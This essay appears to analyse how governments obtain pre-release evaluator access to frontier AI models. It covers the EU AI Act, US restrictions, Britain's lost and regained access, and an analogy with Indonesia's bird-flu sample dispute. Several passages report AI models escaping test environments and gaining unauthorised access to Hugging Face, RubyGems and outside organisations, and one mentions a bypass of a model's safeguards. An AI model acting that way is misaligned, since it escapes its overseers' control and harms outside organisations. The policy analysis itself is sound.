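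Companies have made only limited promises so far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's framework, under which the developer aims to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses a serious unmitigated risk. The developer decides what that information includes and does not commit to publishing its evaluation reports when it releases a model.

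A published report also gives a government less than evaluator access would, because the government can't repeat the tests or add its own from the report alone. Its evaluators need the model to do that before release, and arguing for openness won't get them the model if the developer refuses.

The influenza reply applies more directly to countries that supply things to developers. If a government hands over fraud records or provides native speakers as testers, but its own evaluators can't test the model, it may eventually stop helping, as Indonesia did. Unconditional sharing is most likely to last when the giver loses little and is also protected by what it shares, as with warnings about attacks, testing software and training for foreign evaluators. Governments could share all of these now, without a treaty. An unreleased model is much more valuable to its developer, which will probably want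 something in return for giving foreign evaluators access, unless the law requires that access.

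## The case for requiring access by law and as a condition of sale

Governments do not usually pay companies for permission to check their products. A car maker, for example, must prove that its cars meet safety rules before it can sell them in Europe. Supporters of a market-entry condition would treat frontier models the same way. A state with a large market could require every developer that sells there to give the state's evaluators access to its models. The state would not need to offer computing power, incident data or diplomatic support in return, because a developer that refused would lose its customers there.

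The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024 and takes effect in stages. It gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to test general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Other countries might follow. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026), South Korea and Vietnam already have laws that treat AI as a product, and Canada and Brazil have proposed them. Such laws don't necessarily let regulators test models, but legislatures could add that power.

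### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

*Article 92* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if the information the office has already requested is not enough. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples.

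The Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" about the developer's own tests and safeguards. If it then wants access to the model, it must send a request that states the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. The Office can run the tests itself, or the Commission can appoint outside experts to run them.

Article 92 mentions access through an API, the channel through which customers' software sends queries to a model, and through other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, is much more detailed. The Commission may ask for the model weights, access to the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and alter the model's state as it runs. It may ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It can set minimum speeds so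 that slow responses don't spoil the tests, and it can make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

On paper, this is far more than the few days of queries that most outside evaluators get. But the access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so a developer could argue that testing its model's refusals does not require the weights.

Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with the developer in the previous 12 months. This is a sensible protection, but private evaluators often work directly with developers, and the useful experience they gain could count against their appointment.

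Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its global turnover, or up to €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own", so the Commission would not first have to prove that the model was dangerous.

The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or require the developer to withdraw or recall it. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. For a developer with many European customers, these measures could easily cost more than the fine.

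### How the Commission has used its powers

The EU at first had no legal power to demand access, so it had to ask. In the spring of 2026, European officials wanted to examine Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability worried them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same for Mythos. A Commission spokesman said the EU would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August. Anthropic agreed to share the model in June, after months of requests.

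The approaching deadline may have helped persuade Anthropic, but so may OpenAI's example and the public pressure. The episode is therefore only modest evidence that a legal requirement works, though it does suggest that a government can gain something from such a law before it takes effect.

On 1 September the Commission said it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. According to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), they covered security, independent outside testing and the monitoring of models after release.

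The most serious cases began with accidents during testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

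By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. One of its questions to them was whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

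So far, the Commission has mostly demanded documents. It does not appear to have completed a model evaluation under Article 92 and may not yet be ready to run many. Before the powers took effect, the AI Office had just over 140 staff, of whom just over 40 worked in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. By comparison, the British institute has more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks outside experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of the riskiest models, so the Office still seems to be working out its methods.

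The Commission also needs to know what has gone wrong. According to Soares, OpenAI did not file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that the Act may not cover future incidents.

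### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

The Act regulates products, but the models in these incidents were still in testing. This limit matters beyond the two investigations because foreign evaluators most want to examine models before release.

Lawyers who doubt the Commission's reach can cite several provisions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Other provisions exempt models that exist only for scientific research, and testing before a product goes on sale or into use. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have yet to agree on how far the Office can act before a model's release.

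The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. On this reading, a developer that lets a model escape during an internal test may have broken its duty to assess the risk, even if the test was research. People familiar with the planned investigations made a similar argument to Bloomberg.

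Companies also use some models internally without selling them. Pistillo (2025), of the evaluator Apollo Research, argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act covers many of these models, because it applies to a company that puts an AI system into service "for own use in the Union". On Pistillo's reading, the Act exempts only testing done before internal use begins and models built and used solely for scientific research, so it would not exempt a model that a developer uses to write its software or handle its legal work. The own-use argument seems harder to apply to a model that an American company runs only at its American offices, though Pistillo also considers a provision on systems whose output is used in the EU.

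This may matter in the OpenAI case. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that OpenAI's technical report attributed the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in to an "internal-only research model." Andrš thinks companies can't assume the Act exempts a model just because they keep it in-house.

The Commission's reading seems reasonable for models a developer intends to sell, since assessing their risks only after release would make little sense. But a developer's duty to assess a model before release does not clearly give the Commission a right to test it then. Article 92 allows evaluations of general-purpose AI models, and the definition of such models appears to exclude many still in development. Unless the EU amends the Act, a court may have to decide how far the Commission's power extends.

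### The pathogen argument for conditions of sale

Love argues for conditions of sale in a September 2026 briefing from Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a non-profit organisation that works on access to medicines. The briefing is for negotiators on the PABS annex, who have been trying to secure vaccines for poorer countries through contracts over virus samples and data. Love proposes that governments require any manufacturer that wants to register or sell products for a pandemic to sign a contract with WHO, whether or not it has used samples from the shared system.

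KEI's *De-linking equitable sharing of Pandemic production obligations from access to PABS materials* describes contracts through which WHO would aim for access, in a pandemic, to 20% of a manufacturer's production as it came off the line, at least half of it donated and the rest at affordable prices. Governments would check that a contract existed, while WHO and the companies would negotiate its terms.

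One of Love's four reasons for this approach is that withholding samples gives a country unreliable leverage, because companies can often get the virus elsewhere. COVID-19 spread so widely that samples were easy to find, and many countries have agreed to share pathogens outside the PABS system. Most of what countries could offer in exchange for evaluator access has the same weakness. A developer can hire Hausa speakers in London and get fraud records from another government, but it can reach Nigerian customers only in Nigeria. The developer's position is stronger, because nobody else can supply its unreleased model. Governments therefore have good reason to rely on their markets, where they have more control.

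Love also thinks conditions on access hinder science. Researchers may want to combine a pathogen's sequence with clinical records, protein structures and wastewater data, which is difficult if each has its own contract. If governments secured the benefits when products went on sale, they could allow the data to be shared more freely. The same reasoning supports unconditional sharing of AI incident data and testing tools.

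This works less well for the model itself, which would remain private, and for the test results. Under the Commission's rules, outside experts must keep sensitive information confidential, and the Commission may not disclose business secrets from its proceedings. A government outside the EU might therefore learn little from a European evaluation without a separate agreement to share the findings.

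The briefing's third argument is that tracking who has used a particular sample or sequence may be impractical. Love's main example is an AI model that designs vaccines. Such a model may train on millions of viral sequences, and its parameters blend them together, so nobody can prove that one country's sequence led to a particular product. A country that wanted payment for its contribution to a chatbot's training data would have much the same problem, but it could prove a sale far more easily.

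A test requirement also has a tracking problem, however, because developers often replace and update models. The public might end up using a different version from the one an evaluator tested. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raised a related difficulty with Soares: a company can tell regulators that it has shut down a troublesome model and is now using a different one. The law would have to define how much a model can change before it needs another test.

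Love's last argument is that governments have the most reliable leverage when they authorise a product and when a company sells it. This is probably the strongest of the four arguments for AI, but the AI Act gives the Commission only part of this leverage. A vaccine maker usually needs a regulator's approval before selling a vaccine, whereas a developer can release a general-purpose model without the Commission's approval. The Commission therefore has to notice a problem and then act. A closer equivalent to Love's proposal would require proof of an independent evaluation, or a signed agreement to allow one, before a model went on sale.

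Munoz Tellez and Syam (2026), who support pathogen bargaining, argue in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* that the Pandemic Agreement puts sharing pathogens and sharing benefits on an equal footing. They object to an annex that would require countries to share pathogens but let companies decide whether to join. A condition of sale would partly answer this objection because it would bind companies whether or not they wanted shared samples.

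### Small markets, missed launches and models never sold

Few countries could use this approach on their own. If Malawi demanded access to a model's weights, a developer could stop selling there with little loss. Love acknowledges a similar problem for vaccines, and says the leverage would be considerably greater if enough countries adopted the requirement and donors also refused to buy from companies that didn't comply. For AI, small countries could set a regional requirement or ask development banks to pay only for models that have passed an independent evaluation.

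They might also benefit from European tests without doing anything. If the Commission finds a dangerous fault and makes a developer fix it, the developer may well sell the corrected model everywhere, because separate versions cost money to maintain. But this helps only with faults that the Commission looks for. Article 92 concerns systemic risks "at Union level", and the Commission may never notice a safeguard that fails in Chichewa, a language of Malawi.

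A developer could also respond to a large market's demands by delaying its launch there or not launching there at all. Either would cost it sales and give its competitors an opening, so the threat is most believable when a model earns little in that market or when all the leading developers object to the same rule. A delay may help the government by leaving time for testing. A permanent withdrawal is worse for the government, because the country loses the use of the model while criminals elsewhere can still use it against that country.

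The developer's host state may make the threat more credible. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, according to The Next Web. The EU might hesitate before imposing a similar fine on an AI developer. The United States could also forbid a company to hand over its weights, which would force it to disobey one government or the other. The Commission could avoid some of these conflicts by asking for shallower access, or by testing the model on the developer's own computers, though it might then learn less.

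A condition of sale is weakest for models that the developer doesn't intend to sell. The developer may use its most capable model only for its own research, or give it to a few chosen customers outside the EU. The law could instead apply the requirement to the company, so that any developer selling a model in the EU would also have to let evaluators test its more capable unreleased models. This would go further than the present Act clearly does, and companies would resist it. It would stop them from avoiding a test simply by keeping a model in-house, unless they sold nothing in the EU.

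### When a legal requirement becomes part of a bargain

A legal requirement can also strengthen a government's bargaining position. Countries that offer to accept one joint test in place of many, as proposed in the case for bargaining, have much more to trade if each could otherwise require its own test as a condition of market entry.

The AI Act already allows for negotiation. The AI Office can talk to a developer before requesting access, and the Commission can accept a developer's commitments and make them legally binding. If the EU, South Korea and Brazil all required independent testing, they could agree to recognise an evaluation by a joint team, provided that the developer gave the team deep access and several weeks to work. The developer would save time, and fewer people would be in a position to leak its secrets. Each jurisdiction would get a more thorough test than it could probably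 run alone.

This would be a bargain over how to meet a requirement, and a country that got nothing from the talks could still apply its own law. Supporters of legal access therefore need not reject bargaining altogether, but they would want each government to keep the right to run its own test if the joint evaluation missed something or the developer began to offer less access. A developer might reasonably ask for limits on that right, since a promise of one test is worth much less if any country can demand another whenever it likes.

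## The case for keeping access among security partners

An evaluator who tests whether a model can break into networks may learn how to do it, whereas an inspector who drives a new car learns little that would help a criminal. People who want to keep access among security partners therefore treat the most capable models as national security assets. They think the host state should test such a model first and secure its own systems, then give access to a few partners it trusts to keep secrets.

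In 2026 the US government adopted much of this view, and for a few weeks applied it even to Britain.

### Why the host state would go first

Much of the argument is that early access to a model lets a government fix its own systems before attackers have the same tool. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. If a new model finds a flaw in a program that thousands of banks run, the banks remain exposed until the program's maker writes a fix and they install it, which can take weeks. In that time, anyone else with the model may find the same flaw.

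Claude Mythos turned this into a practical problem. In April, Anthropic gave an early version to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK can learn from Anthropic's Mythos* reports that it was the first model to complete unaided all 32 steps of the British institute's simulated attack on a corporate network. President Trump had earlier revoked the Biden administration's order on safety testing, but Mythos changed his administration's mind, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120. In May, the government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

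Trump put the policy in writing on 2 June in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The test and the threshold are classified. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but very helpful with pathogens could fall outside it.

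The order also gives agencies ways to use a head start. They must set up a clearinghouse through which government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute fixes. They must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The policy is easier to defend because it doesn't benefit only intelligence agencies.

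A second argument is that wider access makes leaks more likely. Every additional evaluator brings more staff with access and more reports on what the model can do, and the version without refusals that evaluators prefer is also the one a thief would want. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, said in October that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). This is a good reason for caution, but it weakens the case against foreign evaluators in particular. An evaluator who only sends queries never holds the weights, so a hostile state would probably attack the developer instead.

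Security partners can also contribute knowledge that a company lacks. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* points out that state institutes have national security information that developers don't. Governments that already exchange intelligence can use this information to check whether a model could carry out the attacks they face, but they are unlikely to share it with a hundred other governments.

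Developers may also be more open with a security partner than with a regulator. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. Britain's AI Security Institute can't fine developers, so they have less to fear from its findings.

### The June order

On the day Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic announced that it was widening access to Mythos. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 is essentially the same model as the company's new Claude Mythos 5, but with more restrictions. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

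In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter, which arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. It said this method had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass.

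British testing had not protected the models from the order. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the British institute had examined both Mythos and Fable before release. Anthropic also listed the institute among the testers who had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards.

The government partly relented on 26 June. In *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported that it had sent Anthropic a letter allowing the release of Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), linked the restrictions to fears that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would misuse the models.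 OpenAI said the same day that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Only a small group of vetted partners, whose details OpenAI gave to the authorities, could use it.

According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general use, but only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5.

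The June order is a poor example of keeping access among security partners, because it excluded people by nationality, whatever their government's relations with Washington, so a British evaluator lost access just as a Russian spy would have. In a note titled *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality.

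### How Britain lost access and regained it

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. On 9 September, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the British institute, although similar American organisations had access. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reported that the company had declined.

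The EU's access was little better. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had just begun testing the older Mythos 5 and could use it only for defence. Techzine reported that ENISA did not have version 5.1 either.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to hold new models back from the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave the reason "Because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan), and said that testing by the US first had been the policy for every new frontier model. The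 British had tested Fable before its release in June, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or Washington had reviewed Fable first.

The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request. Reuters repeated this the next day in a story that The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Much of this account depends on unnamed sources:

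| Event | What someone confirmed publicly | What rests on press reports |
|---|---|---|
| June order | Anthropic published its main terms and time of arrival | How the government learned of the alleged weakness in Fable |
| Easing of 26 June | Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for "a set of US organizations" | The figure of more than 100 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic said only US organisations had it; the British institute's director acknowledged having no access | That Anthropic declined to submit it |
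| September request | Nothing by name; Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment | An unnamed US official explained it to Politico, and an unnamed British official confirmed it to Bloomberg |
| October reversal | Nothing at the time; neither company nor Trump's representatives immediately answered Reuters | The *Telegraph*'s account |

It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 on its own initiative. Butcher writes that a White House order prompted the move. Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to reach more partners at home and abroad, which suggests that the government had some influence on the decision.

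The length of the interruption is also unclear. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. The British institute went without at least one important model for 40 days if the count starts at the launch of Mythos 5.1.

In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri treated access as restored but thought the institute could no longer take it for granted. Anthropic has since released a newer version (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*), and it is not publicly clear whether the British tested it before its release. When a member of Parliament asked in January which companies had given the institute early access, the AI minister, Narayan, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models it tests (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

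### What changed Washington's mind

Neither government appears to have explained the reversal. According to Butcher's summary, the *Telegraph* credited private lobbying by Narayan. Reuters saw a broader softening in the administration's attitude to AI safety, and noted that Trump's new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. The White House had also asked for time to test the models first, and may have finished testing them by October.

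None of these accounts mentions anything that Britain gave in return. Washington seems unlikely to have relented in exchange for lighter regulation, given the timing. Narayan was about to give a speech warning that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves, and to announce stricter rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had also promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common safety standards. Britain could still have made a private concession on something else.

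Britain was already offering useful work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing unreleased models. American officials may have wanted to keep this help, but nobody has reported them saying so. The episode is decent evidence that a close ally can recover access through diplomacy. It provides little evidence about whether a country could gain access by offering a new benefit, or whether a country without Britain's ties to Washington could have recovered it.

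### Access that can end in a day

The most obvious objection to relying on partnership is that the host state can end it at will, as Indonesia did when it stopped sending influenza samples. A written agreement between governments may not prevent this. The 2024 memorandum between the British and American institutes covered sharing access to models, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, yet the White House made its request two years later.

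RUSI objects more to how Washington restricts access than to the restriction itself. Governments outside the United States can't see the criteria for trust or appeal against exclusion. RUSI expects this to push other countries towards building their own models or adopting open-weight ones. British defence companies have joined a project to build a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore has based its national programme on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If many countries do the same, the United States will have less control over who uses advanced AI, which would defeat part of the policy's purpose.

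Supporters of the policy can reply that a host state needs to act fast. If someone finds a way past a model's safeguards, or breaks into an evaluator's computers, a duty to give a month's notice would leave the danger in place for a month. A host state that could never withdraw access would probably admit fewer partners.

This is a good reason to allow sudden suspensions, but a poor reason to leave them unexplained. Anthropic drew a similar distinction in June, when it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a clear legal process based on technical facts. A host state could cut off a partner immediately, then have to give it a reason and a date for review. Some of the evidence might have to stay secret, but the host could surely tell an ally with security clearance more than the government told Anthropic.

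### Risks for countries outside the circle

Most countries have no chance of becoming trusted partners. Ethiopia's government, for example, would have to rely on whatever the US government chose to tell it about a new model.

Supporters of keeping access among security partners reply that testing also benefits countries without access. When an evaluator with access finds a flaw in a common web browser and the browser's maker fixes it, users everywhere get the fix. Partners can also pass on warnings. The British institute published its tests of Mythos within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and two days later the British government wrote an open letter to business leaders. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said many other countries wanted to learn from this work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain planned to work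 with France, Germany and Canada, and in May it announced an agreement with Australia, described in DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026).

This reply is convincing for software that the whole world uses, but less so for a payment system used only in Ethiopia, because evaluators in London or Washington have little reason to look for flaws in it. Outsiders also depend on the partners having access and being free to publish. In September 2026, the partner that had published the April results did not have access to Mythos 5.1, so it could not warn anyone about that model from its own tests.

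### Whether other countries would believe the results

If only the host state tests a model, other governments must decide whether to trust that state's testing. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of the British institute. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* said that CAISI would probably continue to test models internally but might no longer be free to publish its findings.

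That matters abroad because CAISI also evaluates Chinese models. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Budd cites CAISI's published evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If CAISI publicly criticised Chinese models and kept its findings on American ones private, a foreign government could reasonably suspect it of protecting American companies. The executive order lists "global AI dominance" among the administration's aims, which would strengthen the suspicion. Within the United States, *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that cuts to agencies and susceptibility to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's oversight of AI.

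Supporters of the policy reply that a detailed report on a model's hacking ability can help attackers, so some secrecy is unavoidable. They add that the US government has to defend its own networks against these models, which gives it a strong reason to test them honestly.

The second answer explains why the US government would want to know about a danger, but not why it would tell anyone else. The NSA, which sets the threshold for covered models, also spies on foreign networks, so it may sometimes prefer that a flaw stay unpatched. Other governments would have to trust that its silence meant it had found no danger.

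A trusted partner could help here if other countries trust it too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the British institute could be an "honest broker" because neither AI superpower created it. The institute could check the American results and publish a summary without the dangerous details. But other governments would trust that summary less if Washington could exclude the institute at will, because they might wonder whether it had softened a report to keep its access.

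## Who has the leverage to make a bargain

A country can bargain for evaluator access only if it can withhold something that the developer or its host state wants. The first disagreement among the four positions is over how many countries can do this.

Indonesia's dispute with WHO over bird flu is probably the best evidence on who has the leverage to make a bargain. Indonesia had little money or power compared with the countries that made vaccines, but it controlled something they wanted and tried to trade it.

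### How countries shared influenza viruses before 2006

WHO's Global Influenza Surveillance Network had run for more than 50 years without a treaty. Countries sent samples to one of four collaborating centres, in the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia (Irwin, *Indonesia, H5N1, and Global Health Diplomacy*). A WHO committee then chose the strains most likely to infect people in the coming months, and manufacturers made vaccines against them (Garrett and Fidler, *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, 2007). They typically made 250 to 300 million doses a year, mostly for people in developed countries.

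This caused little trouble with seasonal flu. In UN News' *Indonesia, UN reach accord on bird flu virus samples and vaccine access*, David Heymann, the WHO official who negotiated with Indonesia, said the network's practices suited seasonal vaccine, which few developing countries bought. H5N1, a strain of bird flu, was different because every government feared it would start to spread easily between people. Indonesia reported its first human cases in 2005. By the end of 2007 it had 116, more than any other country, and over 80% of the patients had died.

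### Why Indonesia stopped sending samples

Four Indonesian scientists and officials, including the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, gave their government's account in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008). CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008) summarises their complaints. From April 2006, foreign scientists presented results from Indonesian viruses at meetings without asking or telling Indonesia. Others offered Indonesian experts co-authorship only when a paper was nearly finished. WHO's guidance of March 2005 said its laboratories would seek permission before publishing such results or passing viruses outside the network.

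In May 2006, H5N1 infected eight members of one Indonesian family (seven confirmed cases and one probable) and killed seven of them. Critics accused Indonesia of sharing the genetic data with too few researchers. In response, the government put its sequences in a public database. It also stopped sending samples abroad to confirm cases, but still sent them to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for risk assessment and vaccine work.

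Late that year, a journalist told Indonesian officials that an Australian company planned a vaccine based on a virus Indonesia had given the network. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified H5N1 samples without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia then stopped sending samples. *Haggling over viruses* (Elbe, 2010) dates the decision to December 2006, while the Indonesian officials date it to January 2007.

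In 2005 Supari had found money to buy Tamiflu, an antiviral drug, for Indonesian patients, but wealthy countries with no human cases had already bought up the supply. Australia and Thailand eventually shared theirs. Supari expected wealthy countries to buy up a vaccine in the same way. In her book about the dispute, she wrote that she was "happy" to learn that the Indonesian strain was more virulent than others, which made it the best basis for a vaccine, because it gave her country "bargaining power!"

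Critics doubted her motives. Some Indonesian officials told the researcher Paul Forster that she was distracting attention from other political failures, and others noted that defying the West would please nationalist and Islamist parties. Her accusation that the United States was using the samples to develop biological weapons weakened her case. Mike Leavitt, the US health secretary, summed up Indonesia's position as "share samples, get paid". An adviser to Supari replied, in a report by the Taipei Times (2008), that rather than money, Indonesia wanted a way to make pandemic vaccines accessible to developing countries, perhaps through bulk buying or lower prices for poorer countries.

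Indonesia's conduct mostly supports the adviser. According to Elbe, in February 2007 WHO offered Indonesia a laboratory upgrade and as much vaccine as it needed. Supari refused because she wanted a right to benefits rather than charity. But Indonesia also pursued its own advantage. That same month, it reached a tentative deal with Baxter, an American company, to exchange samples for help with vaccine production.

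### The claim to own a virus

Supari argued that Indonesia had sovereignty over viruses found on its territory, as it did over its plants and animals. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) finds the legal argument plausible. No treaty required members of the influenza network to share samples, and the international health rules then in force did not cover influenza. Indonesia could also cite the Convention on Biological Diversity, whose definition of genetic material includes microbes.

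Fidler nonetheless thinks the Convention was a poor fit. Its negotiators wanted to help countries conserve and profit from resources they had looked after. Nobody in Indonesia had cultivated H5N1, and everyone hoped to eradicate it. Parties to the Convention had treated bird flu as a threat to biodiversity.

The other legal argument concerned the revised International Health Regulations, which took effect in June 2007 and require states to give WHO "public health information" about possible international emergencies. The US delegation said that this included virus samples, and WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, also argued that withholding them would break the rules. Indonesia replied that a sample is a physical object, not information. The Regulations do not expressly mention a duty to share samples, though it is hard to see how WHO could assess a new virus properly without samples.

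Indonesia's possession of the virus samples mattered more than either argument, because nobody had a practical way to make it share them. Developers are in the same position when a foreign government asks for a model that no law obliges them to provide.

### From Jakarta to the PIP Framework

WHO and Indonesia announced a settlement in February 2007, but it did not last. In March, Supari demanded a "legally binding" guarantee, according to CIDRAP News' *Indonesia wants legal pact on sharing H5N1 samples* (2007). Later that month, after WHO officials and delegates from other affected countries met in Jakarta, Supari promised to resume sending samples immediately. News agencies reported that WHO would in return give no samples to companies without the source country's permission, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO, Indonesia reach accord on virus sharing* (2007). Heymann himself promised only "consultation"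 with the minister, which would not have given Indonesia a veto.

The delegates also backed a vaccine stockpile for developing countries and help for those countries to produce their own vaccines. Japan and the United States had provided $18 million towards flu vaccine production in six countries, including Indonesia. A second meeting that week, with ministers from many more countries, adopted a declaration asking WHO to set up ways to share both viruses and vaccines.

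In May, Supari told the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, that samples were on their way to Tokyo. By August, WHO had received only three specimens, and those that arrived in May contained virus fragments too damaged to use, according to WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples* (2007).

The assembly had meanwhile spent six days negotiating a resolution in private. Gerhardsen (2007) reports in *WHO Moves Closer to Guidelines on Avian Flu Sharing, Access* that delegates worked from three texts: an earlier WHO draft, an American proposal on sharing viruses, and a proposal on vaccine access from a group of developing countries led by Indonesia. The resolution, reproduced in WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness* (2008), covered both virus sharing and vaccine access. Members recognised states' sovereign rights over their biological resources and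 urged one another to share viruses promptly. They asked the director-general to set up an international vaccine stockpile, propose ways to distribute affordable vaccine, and have a working group draft standard terms for sharing viruses, but no country or company promised any doses.

The remaining talks took almost four years. In November 2007, delegates from about 100 countries admitted "a breakdown of trust" in the network and agreed that WHO should track every shared sample. Indonesia insisted on a standard contract for each sample that would require its permission for any commercial use. The United States objected that such terms would discourage companies from developing vaccines. Leavitt agreed that vaccine supply was a legitimate concern but did not want to link it to samples, because he thought the demands would never end.

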